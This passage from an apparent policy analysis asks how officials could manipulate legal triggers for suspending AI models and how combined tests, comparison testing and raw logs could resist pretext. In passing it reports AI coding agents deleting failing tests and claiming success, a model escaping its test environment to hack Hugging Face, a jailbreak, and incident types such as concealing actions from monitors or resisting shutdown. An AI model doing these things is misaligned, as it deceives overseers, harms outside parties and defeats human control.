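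A Secretary with weak evidence could then let a provisional order lapse. Courts could review a provisional order only after a final order followed it, except for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. An official could therefore take a model off the market for up to 45 days without making the full finding, publishing the reasons or defending the evidence in court. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A developer could argue that an order was retaliation for its speech, as Anthropic did over the supply-chain designation, but that complaint doesn't clearly fit the exception for constitutional claims.

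The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were "materially different". That would stop an official from reissuing the first order every 45 days. But it might not stop an official who waited for a new jailbreak, and Anthropic thinks no developer can rule out new jailbreaks.

An order could also cover models whose own abilities nobody had assessed. Unless it provided otherwise, it would apply to modified versions of the named model and to any model that the developer later trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs. This would stop a developer from evading a suspension by copying the model under a new name. But developers routinely use one model to write training data for the next, so an order against one could hold up its successors too.

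One clause would make it harder to restrict a model on a pretext. The emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could no longer avoid the hearing by using an export law for that purpose. However, the clause depends on the reason the official gives. An official who cited espionage or an untrustworthy supplier, truthfully or not, could argue that the clause didn't apply. The Pentagon's March designation rested on such a reason.

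### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The House's published version of the bill is the text as introduced. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The first two gates concern money:

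- the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing, as the Secretary determines;
- the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Cost is easier to manipulate than an operation count because it also depends on the price of computing. In the earlier example, a developer ran 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If a long contract costs $1.20 per chip-hour and an hourly rental costs $3, the same run costs $86 million or $216 million. The bill doesn't specify which kind of contract counts, or whether to use the price at the time of training or at the time of the order. Since the bill covers computing used to "develop" the system, the Secretary could also include failed experiments.

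Revenue seems harder to manipulate, because accountants check it and tax authorities keep records of it. It works well for a company that sells little besides AI, but if a company builds a model into its search engine or office software, somebody has to decide how much of the revenue came from the model. A new model released in June earned nothing the year before, so a literal reading would exempt it until January. The Secretary could apply that reading to spare one company, while counting all of another company's AI revenue together.

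Even a clear reading of the definitions might not last, because the Secretary would have to update both by rule within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and the importance of covering work that affects national security, along with any others the Secretary "determines relevant". The usual rulemaking requirements would slow changes and create a public record. But the Secretary could raise or lower the threshold in either definition, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows only increases.

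### Incidents as triggers

Unlike every measure discussed so far, the third gate depends on something that has already happened. The Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a forecast or a test score would not be enough. Some incidents leave evidence that outsiders can check, but identifying others depends almost entirely on how someone interprets the model's behaviour.

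| Covered incident | What outsiders could check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 deaths | Death certificates, hospital records | Whether the system caused them |
| At least $100 million in economic damage | Repair bills, insurance claims | Which indirect losses count |
| Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction | Logs, if the developer releases them | Whether the system resisted or the software failed |
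| Concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitor | Very little | What the system "intended" |
| Loss of control | Very little | Which goal the developer intended |

Deaths are the hardest incidents to invent. A false report of ten deaths would need ten names, and families, doctors and journalists could contradict it. It is easier to exaggerate an AI system's role in real deaths. If a hospital's AI scheduling system fails during a flu epidemic and 12 patients die after delays, experts could disagree about how many would otherwise have lived. The conduct must also be "unintended" by the developer or operator, so the gate doesn't cover a system that did what its operator wanted.

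Damage thresholds give officials even more discretion. Suppose a faulty AI agent takes a payment network offline for half a day. Repairs cost $15 million and the network loses $30 million in fees. Shops also lose $80 million in sales, but customers make most of those purchases the next day. A Secretary could defend a total of $45 million without the shops' lost sales or $125 million with them. A law that counted only repair costs and insured losses would be harder to manipulate, though it would miss some real harm.

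The last two incidents in the table require no deaths or damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An AI coding agent that can't fix a fault might delete the test that detects it and report success, which is arguably both pursuing an unintended goal and concealment. Leading models have done things like this in ordinary use. If all of them do it, the Secretary can truthfully find that any leading developer has had a covered incident and choose which one to act against.

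The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a service with millions of users over one deleted test. But the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate, and could describe the deletion as an early sign of a system escaping human control. Some researchers would agree, since small deceptions may be the only warning before a large one, and a law that applied only after ten deaths might come too late. But any law that lets officials act on such warnings also gives them more to interpret.

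Developers would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary would then have a record in the company's own words, which is harder to dismiss as invented. The requirement would also expose candid companies more than secretive ones. If four developers report 2, 9, 12 and 15 incidents, the Secretary could cite the highest count as evidence against the fourth, which may only have looked harder for problems.

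### The exclusion for testing

None of these incidents counts if it happens in "red-teaming", which means trying to make a system misbehave in a controlled setting, or in other structured testing. This exclusion rules out most of the ways officials could manipulate dangerous-capability evaluations. The Secretary couldn't give a model 35 attempts at each task, or strip out its safeguards, and treat the result as a covered incident. Developers could also test their models harshly without creating grounds for a shutdown. But the government couldn't use this power against a model that had proved dangerous only in testing.

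The boundary is uncertain for one of the events that inspired the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, from Lieu's office (2026), cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The exclusion could apply because the model was being tested when it escaped. But Hugging Face was a real victim outside any controlled setting, so treating the break-in as an incident seems more sensible. The bill's text doesn't settle the question, so an official could answer it differently for different companies.

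The announcement's other example matches the bill's text even less well. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and presents the bill as a solution. But the department's order followed a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. If their work was structured testing, it couldn't count as a covered incident. If an ordinary user had found the same jailbreak, the Secretary could argue that Fable had disobeyed its developer in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the bill's examples of loss of control. The model would be equally dangerous in both cases, but only the second could lead to a shutdown.

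The bill requires little evidence for an order. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and report the determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the Secretary to publish it or give the company written reasons. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. No answer within five days would count as a refusal, so the Secretary could reject the company's evidence without discussing it. An appeals court could then review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order.

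The bill would at least help preserve evidence, because a company under an order would have to keep the model's parameters and operating records, which could later show what the system had done. However, disclosure laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit under the bill, so outsiders would depend on the company to release its own copy.

### The European Union's AI Act

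The European Commission can put a model in the AI Act's "systemic risk" category in either of two ways. The first is the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs there. This presumption is fairly hard to abuse because the developer supplies the first compute estimate and can try to rebut the presumption.

The second route is designation by the Commission under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These cover the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, reach in the European market and the number of registered users. The Act sets no weights or minimum score, but it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. If a model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, had ordinary benchmark scores and served 12,000 businesses,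 the Commission could designate it by stressing its popularity. It could also decline to designate a similar model by stressing its low compute. In each case it would have to address whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it would have a lot of discretion in how it justified its answer.

An alert from the Act's scientific panel must give facts and reasons, which creates a record that an official didn't write. But the Commission selects the panel's members, can ignore its alerts and can designate a model without an alert. The panel therefore makes it easier to catch a dangerous model that officials have overlooked, but it doesn't stop them from designating a harmless one. It would be a stronger safeguard if designation required an alert.

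An official would gain little from a false designation on its own. The developer would have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it could keep selling the model. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, so a company can see whether a rival's similar model is missing. But a wrongly designated developer would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and would then need reasons that have arisen since the decision.

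The power to take a model off the market is separate, and it is the most severe measure in Article 93 with the least specific condition. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article also lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", without repeating the condition about an evaluation or limiting the power to models in the systemic-risk category. General principles of EU law limit this discretion somewhat, because the Commission must act proportionately, state the exact grounds and normally hear the developer first. But an official looking for a pretext would still find it easier to use this power than to argue about a model's training compute.

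### Superintelligence, licences and nationalisation

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would prepare options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", and help Congress assess the risk of "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this by long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across many fields and the potential to modify itself to escape human control.

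Officials could easily stretch each part of that definition. Models already work unsupervised for hours and beat experts in some fields, and officials could find "potential" self-modification without anyone having seen it happen. But they could not take over a company on a finding of superintelligence alone, because the programme would send a recommendation to Congress, which would have to pass another law. A distorted test could still help persuade Congress to pass it.

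The bill's more immediate power doesn't depend on a finding of danger. Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model parameters and other information needed to run the programme. A developer that failed to comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A hostile official could keep asking one company for more material and treat each delay as a failure to comply, without distorting any test results. The bill limits officials more on compute, because the Secretary of Energy could replace the 10²⁶ definition only with Congress's approval.

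The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The precursor provision matters more to an official who wants to act now, because it can apply to a system that nobody considers superintelligent. Reason, a libertarian magazine, said in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, officials could choose which leading developer to act against first. Supporters can answer that a ban is useless if it applies only once superintelligence exists.

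Two proposals from December 2026 would give officials more of the decision. Hashim and colleagues explain that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing law, an official may be able to stop a release by delaying approval, without finding that the model is dangerous. The official could say that the tests are still under review, which is hard to disprove.

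The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, the Secretary might have to judge models before the government had set its safety standards, leaving developers with no official standard to cite in their defence. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Whether a company exceeded its limit could then depend on the measure used, since OpenAI's progress sped up sharply in 2026 when measured by log-perplexity but not when measured by the Epoch index.

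The table compares the powers with the most detailed gates.

| Text | Gates | Finder | Required record | Weakest gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, and a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary basis; written reasons for skipping notice | The preliminary determination, which needs no technical assessment |
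| FRONTIER Act, final order | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a provisional order in effect | Secretary of Commerce | Written facts and reasons; a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods | A "present or impending" risk, with no stated probability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing cost over $100 million, revenue of at least $500 million, and a covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Concealment or loss of control, with no minimum harm |
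| EU AI Act, designation | Over 10²⁵ FLOP without a successful rebuttal, or the Annex XIII criteria | European Commission | Reasoned decision | Annex XIII, which has no weights or minimum score |
| EU AI Act, market restriction | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Exact grounds | The same phrase, since it is the only gate |
| Risk Evaluation Act, bar on release | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, and failure to take part or supply material | Secretary of Energy, who requests the material | The request and the developer's response | What counts as "necessary" material |

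## Which combinations resist pretext best

A legislature that doesn't trust any single measure can require several. Whether this helps depends on how easily officials can manipulate each one and how the law combines them. In the ratings below, "strong" means the measure makes a false or stretched finding hard to get.

| Test | Training compute | Dangerous-capability evaluation | General capability score | Expert or intelligence judgment |
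|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the raw data? | Strong: the developer keeps its own logs | Weak: the testers may have the only logs | Strong: many testers publish results | Weak: it is in government files |
| Can an outsider reproduce it? | Fair: only roughly, without the logs | Fair: yes, with the model and the tasks | Strong: the code and data are public | Weak: nobody can rerun an opinion |
| How many judgment calls? | Fair: mainly what to count | Weak: tasks, tools, attempts and scoring | Fair: which version and which benchmarks | Weak: it is all judgment |
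| What does a false reading cost? | Fair: little if it is small, a lot if it is large | Weak: often just an email | Strong: one altered result barely moves the total | Weak: one edit or one appointment |
| How fast is exposure? | Strong: days, if the developer opens its logs | Fair: weeks, if others can still test the model | Strong: hours, by repeating the calculation | Weak: months, through courts or records requests |
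| Does it separate leading developers? | Weak: all of them may be over the threshold | Fair: on some tasks, if the test is large | Weak: the leaders are a few points apart | Weak: a panel can find a difference between any two |

The ratings for compute assume fixed counting rules, and those for general scores assume a public index such as Epoch AI's. Compute and general scores are the hardest to falsify but the poorest evidence of what harm a model could do, which is the main reason to combine them with more direct evidence of danger. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with capability evaluations, and the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

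### The arithmetic of combined gates

Suppose an official wants to suspend a company whose model is harmless. The probability that the official can get a false finding is 0.9 if an appointee judges the model, 0.8 if the official may choose the evaluation method (a "flexible" evaluation), and 0.1 if the evaluation follows a published method and a second body must repeat it (a "rerun" evaluation). These numbers are invented, but their order follows from the ratings above.

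| What the law requires | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| Either the judgment or the rerun evaluation | 0.91 |
| Both the judgment and the flexible evaluation | 0.72 if independent, up to 0.80 if the same official controls both |
| Both the judgment and the rerun evaluation | 0.09 if independent, never above 0.10 |
| Any two of the three | About 0.75 |

When either gate is enough, the official fails only if the attempts to manipulate both gates fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Adding a strict test as an alternative makes the law slightly easier to abuse than relying on the appointee's judgment alone. The official can ignore any number of strict tests that a legislature adds with "or" and use the weakest gate.

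Joining gates with "and" makes pretext harder, because the official has to get through the strictest one. But the combination is still weak if the official can influence every gate. If one official appoints the judge and also chooses the test method, the judge will probably agree whenever the test gives the desired result. The two gates then stop the official no more often than the test would alone.

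If any two of the three measures are enough, the official has about a 0.75 chance of succeeding, and 0.72 of that comes from cases where both weak measures give a false result, whatever the rerun evaluation shows. Adding more weak measures makes voting worse. If a law required three out of five measures, each with a 0.8 chance of a false result, the official would succeed 94 percent of the time. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, so it works well only if each measure is hard to manipulate. With five independent measures, each with a 0.1 chance of a false result, the official would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

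A compute gate doesn't protect leading developers from a false finding once they have all passed it. An official can truthfully show that the target is over the threshold, so the probability of meeting this condition is 1. If the law also requires an appointee's judgment, the chance of a false finding is 0.9, the same as with the judgment alone. The gate still protects start-ups and universities that are below the threshold.

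All these figures are for a single attempt. If a company releases six models a year and the official can try to make a finding about each, even the rerun evaluation has about a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of giving at least one false result that year. A law can reduce this risk by requiring the official to publish failed attempts, so that a court can see if a finding came on the sixth try.

Strict gates also miss some dangerous models. If the judgment catches 95 percent of dangerous models and the rerun evaluation catches 80 percent, a law that requires both will miss 24 percent of them, assuming the two are independent.

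### Tests that somebody wants to distort

Economists have studied how to design tests that someone will try to distort, though they usually assume the cheat is a company or a student. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses the example of car makers that rig emissions tests. In its model, a designer publishes a test, and an agent who always wants approval secretly falsifies the input. A decision-maker who sees only the result then approves or rejects. Falsifying costs the agent more the further the input is from the truth. For a capability trigger, the agent is the Secretary, who wants a court to approve a finding.

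Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the test should demand more than the standard that really matters. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score is at least 50. Suppose also that, for each point the Secretary adds, the risk of exposure and the favours owed to accomplices offset a tenth of what the finding is worth to the Secretary. The Secretary will then add at most ten points, so a threshold of 60 protects every model with a true score below 50. A model with a true score of 55 would still meet the threshold, but only if the Secretary exaggerated its score by five points. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". It is efficient in their theoretical model, but a legislature could hardly rely on it, because an honest Secretary would not exaggerate.

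The method also fails when falsifying is easy. If the finding is worth 100 times the effort of adding one point, the Secretary has reason to add up to 100 points, so no threshold on a 100-point test is high enough. As the effort needed to falsify approaches zero, even the best test becomes uninformative. An appointee's judgment is close to this extreme because an official can change it with one edit, and a higher standard on paper would not make it much more reliable.

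When falsifying takes no effort or money, the decision-maker can learn something only by detecting it. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume perfect detection, which no real audit achieves, but their analysis shows that detection alone may not be enough. In a version with two possible results, the agent cheats exactly as much as the decision-maker will tolerate, and the decision-maker is no better informed than without a test. A judge who discounts a manipulated score instead of rejecting it could face the same problem. If the decision-maker can commit to rejecting every falsified result, the agent has no reason to cheat. A trigger could apply the same rule by voiding any finding whose record omits a test run, even if the remaining evidence looks adequate.

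Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much a decision should depend on data that people have reason to distort. In their model:

reported figure = true figure + manipulability × weight × gaming ability

People differ in their gaming ability, which is how far they will distort a reported figure. The more weight a decision gives the figure, the more they distort it and the less informative it becomes. The decision-maker should therefore commit in advance to relying on the figure less than will seem best once it arrives.

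In the paper's worked example, a decision-maker who doesn't expect any distortion gives the figure a weight of 1. One who keeps adjusting to the distortion ends up at 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59. By the paper's formula, a weight of 1 is no better than ignoring the figure, whereas 0.59 removes about 70 percent of the mean squared error. If the stakes are four times as high, the best weight falls to about 0.28. A manipulable measure should therefore count for less when officials are considering a long suspension than when they are considering a request for more tests.

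A threshold makes the whole penalty depend on one point. Under the Network Safety Act, a model that scores 49 faces no penalty, while one that scores 50 faces a 180-day suspension. If the Act instead imposed nine days for every point above 40, up to 180 days, inflating a score from 49 to 50 would add only nine days to the suspension. But models that are now exempt would face short suspensions, and an official could still inflate a score by 20 points.

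The model covers only rules in which the decision changes linearly with the figure, so it supports a graduated penalty only indirectly. It also assumes that people differ in how much they distort. An honest Secretary adds no points, a hostile one might add 30, and a court can't tell which kind it is dealing with. If every Secretary added exactly ten points, the court could subtract ten and recover the true figure.

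### What catastrophe bonds teach

Insurers and governments have long had to choose between a measure that is close to the harm and one that is hard to distort. A catastrophe bond pays its sponsor, usually an insurer or a government, if a stated disaster happens, and the investors lose their money. The payment can depend on the sponsor's own losses (a loss-based trigger) or on a measurement such as wind speed, air pressure or earthquake magnitude (an index trigger).

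The OECD's *Catastrophe bonds in Asia and the Pacific* describes the trade-off between loss-based and index triggers. Loss-based triggers match what the sponsor needs, but the sponsor may be careless about losses that investors will cover, and checking the losses can delay payment by two or three years. Bonds with other triggers pay in about three months. Index triggers are also more transparent, but they can fail to pay after a terrible disaster or pay too much after a mild one, a mismatch the industry calls "basis risk".

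When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in 2024, the prime minister declared the island a disaster area, but Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the country's index-triggered bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not reach the agreed level. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the bond paid the full $150 million. The World Bank (2025), which issued the bond, announced the payout on 7 November, after an outside company compared the storm's central pressure and path, as recorded by the US National Hurricane Center, with levels agreed in advance. Jamaican officials could not have triggered the payout by declaring an emergency. Jamaica has since replaced the bond with one that provides $200 million of cover, according to the World Bank (2026).

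This evidence doesn't show that index triggers are always better. About 75 percent of the market in 2023 used loss-based triggers, and the OECD says the evidence that sponsors abuse them is mixed. One study it cites found that insurers took less care before a disaster, but did not find that they handled claims worse afterwards. Investors can demand a higher return if they expect abuse, but a developer can't charge the government more for the risk of a false finding. The developer therefore needs a measure that is hard to distort more than investors do.

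The AI equivalent of a loss-based trigger is a count of deaths or economic damage, and the nearest equivalent of an index trigger is a public score of general capability. Unlike air pressure, which is a physical quantity, a capability score depends on which benchmarks go into it. A government's AI testers may also report to the official who wants the finding, while the US National Hurricane Center has no stake in whether Jamaica gets paid.

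Catastrophe bonds also pay automatically. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), a theoretical study, distinguishes an ordinary test, which produces a signal that somebody reads before deciding, from a score-based mechanism, which turns the score directly into a decision. If the Network Safety Act suspended every model that scored 50 or more, the Secretary could not spare a favoured company, but also could not spare a harmless model that scored 50 by luck. Automatic consequences are therefore best suited to mild powers, such as requiring more tests.

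Some catastrophe bonds apply several triggers in sequence, and researchers have proposed combining an index-linked bond with ordinary insurance that covers what the index misses. An AI law could similarly start closer monitoring automatically at a fixed score but require direct evidence of danger for a suspension.

### Testing comparison models the same way

A duty to test comparison models is the most useful addition because it is the best defence against selective enforcement. Before suspending a model, the institute would have to run the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and scoring rule, on the leading model from every other large developer and on the best model that anyone can download. It would either remove the safeguards from every model or leave them all in place. The Secretary would then have to treat any model with a similar or higher score the same way, or justify the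 difference to a court.

If four models scored 56, 57, 58 and 61 and the Secretary suspended only the second, the record would show that two models with higher scores were still on sale. To suspend the second lawfully, the Secretary would probably have to suspend the others too, including any whose owners have friends in government. The duty also makes it less useful to choose a favourable method, because allowing ten attempts per network raises every model's score. The downloadable model's score shows how much danger the target adds. If the downloadable model scores 55, suspending a model that scores 57 prevents little.

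An official would respond by looking for differences the rule doesn't cover. The institute might use a scaffold that suits the target, or choose tasks the target is good at. It might also compare the target only with old models. To prevent this, the law should specify the comparison set, such as each developer's highest-ranked model on a public index. An official could also ignore capability and cite a reason that no test measures, such as a loss of trust, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in March 2026.

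The best objection is that developers could excuse dangerous models by pointing to one another's, which is why the FRONTIER Act restricts such comparisons. But a law can allow comparisons as evidence of unequal treatment but not as evidence that a model is harmless. If all four models are dangerous, the remedy is to suspend all four. The duty to compare models would also slow the government in an emergency. A legislature could address this by allowing a provisional order that lapses unless the institute finishes the comparison within, say, 14 days.

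### Methods and thresholds fixed in advance

If the law fixes the method and threshold before a case arises, an official can't redefine "broken into" or switch to the ten-attempt rule after seeing a company's score. The official's obvious response is to alter the formula's inputs. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) documents Colombian officials doing this with a poverty score.

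From 1994, Colombia interviewed poor households and scored them from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Local politicians could gain votes by getting more people into the programme.

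Camacho and Conover examined records covering about 18 million people. After local officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997, the number of families dropped sharply just above the threshold score of 47. Recalculating the scores from the recorded answers mostly gave the same results, so people had generally not overwritten the final scores. Some municipalities had many families with almost identical answers in the same month, and 97 percent of those families scored below 47. The drop at the threshold was larger where mayoral elections were closer. National agencies' household surveys, which did not decide who got benefits, had no such drop.

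Colombia's experience is the best objection to publishing a method, because the formula showed officials which answers would produce the score they wanted. But secrecy would not solve the problem for an AI trigger, because the officials who run the test have to know the method. Colombia's safeguards failed because the municipalities controlled the answers. An AI law with a published method could avoid this by having someone other than the Secretary choose the model version, set up the test and record the results.

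A fixed method also goes out of date. In an extreme case, *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), the Court of Appeal upheld the investors' reading of Argentina's GDP-linked securities, under which the country in effect has to keep measuring growth by its 1993 method until the securities expire in 2035. The experts on both sides agreed that no statistical office had ever maintained an outdated series in this way. An AI test would become obsolete far sooner, so the law has to allow changes to it.

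### Changes that apply only to future models

Changes to a threshold or to how it is measured are less open to abuse if they apply only to models that don't exist yet, because an official then can't lower a threshold to catch a model whose score is already known. If the terms of Argentina's securities had required new methods to apply only to future years, the country would have had to calculate its 2013 growth the old way and could not have used the change as a reason to refuse payment.

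Such a rule is worthwhile because the choice of measurement method can change the result substantially. The investors pointed out that Argentina's economy grew 6.76 percent in 2008 by the 1993 method and 3.10 percent by the 2004 method. GDP, like a model's hacking score, has no single correct measurement, so neither figure is false.

An official could wait for the company's next release, which may be a few months away. The law also has to define which models count as future ones. If a new rule covers every model released after a certain date, an official can target a model that has finished training and whose test results the government already knows. If it covers only models whose training starts after that date, developers can avoid it by continuing to update an old model. A legislature could use the start of training as the general rule and treat a large update, such as one that uses more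 than a third of the original training compute, as a new model.

The strongest objection to applying a new test only to future models is that someone may discover a new danger in a model already on sale. For example, researchers might find a technique that triples every model's hacking ability, and the new test would not cover existing models. An exception could extend a change to existing models if it covers every developer's models and a court approves it first. Officials would find it harder to aim such a change at one company, although they could still do so by setting a threshold just below one model's score.

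### Raw logs for the developer

Giving the developer the complete test logs makes it much harder to invent data or choose favourable runs. The logs would also reveal a faulty setup or an unusually generous definition of success. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's terms, this makes falsification harder to carry out and easier to detect.

An official who expects this could run practice tests off the record, classify the logs or withhold them until the suspension is nearly over. The law could counter the last two tactics by ending the suspension automatically if the developer or its cleared experts don't receive the logs within three days. Practice tests would be harder to prevent. Logs also don't help a developer that scored above the threshold in a fair test while its rivals went untested.

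The main argument against disclosure is that a developer could train its next model on the tasks in the logs. The institute would then have to replace those tasks after each disputed finding, which could be expensive, but suspensions should be rare enough for it to afford this. The logs of comparison models also contain competitors' work, so the developer might receive only the scores while a court-appointed expert examines the rest.

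### Two measures from different holders

Requiring two measures protects a developer best when no single official has access to both sets of data. Suppose an official has a 0.1 probability of being able to falsify each of two evaluations. If different organisations hold the data and the official has to corrupt each one independently, the probability of falsifying both is 0.01. If one organisation holds all the data, that probability could be as high as 0.1, in which case the second evaluation would add no protection.

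Argentina's securities had separate conditions for the level and growth of GDP, but one statistics office produced both figures, and the office came under the ministry that decided whether to pay. A single change of method could therefore affect both conditions. Jamaica's bond had only one kind of trigger, but the storm data, the calculation and the payment each involved a different organisation.

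For the Network Safety Act, the second measure could be an evaluation by a foreign government's institute or a laboratory that a court chooses. An official would respond by pressuring whoever holds the second set of data. A cloud company with large government contracts might not want to contradict the Secretary about a customer's training compute, and a foreign government might not want to contradict the Secretary while negotiating a trade deal. Having the court choose the second evaluator only after the first result is in would help, because the official would not know in advance whom to pressure.

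The best objection is that organisations outside the government have their own interests. Amazon, whose researchers' report preceded the June 2026 order, had a stake in Anthropic, and another company in that position might be a competitor. Independence from the official is also not enough if the measure has little to do with danger. A company's tax records are separate from the institute's test logs and hard to falsify, but high revenue doesn't make a claim about hacking more likely to be true. If every leading developer meets the revenue threshold, an official still has to falsify only the hacking score. Both measures therefore need to test for the danger the law is meant to prevent.
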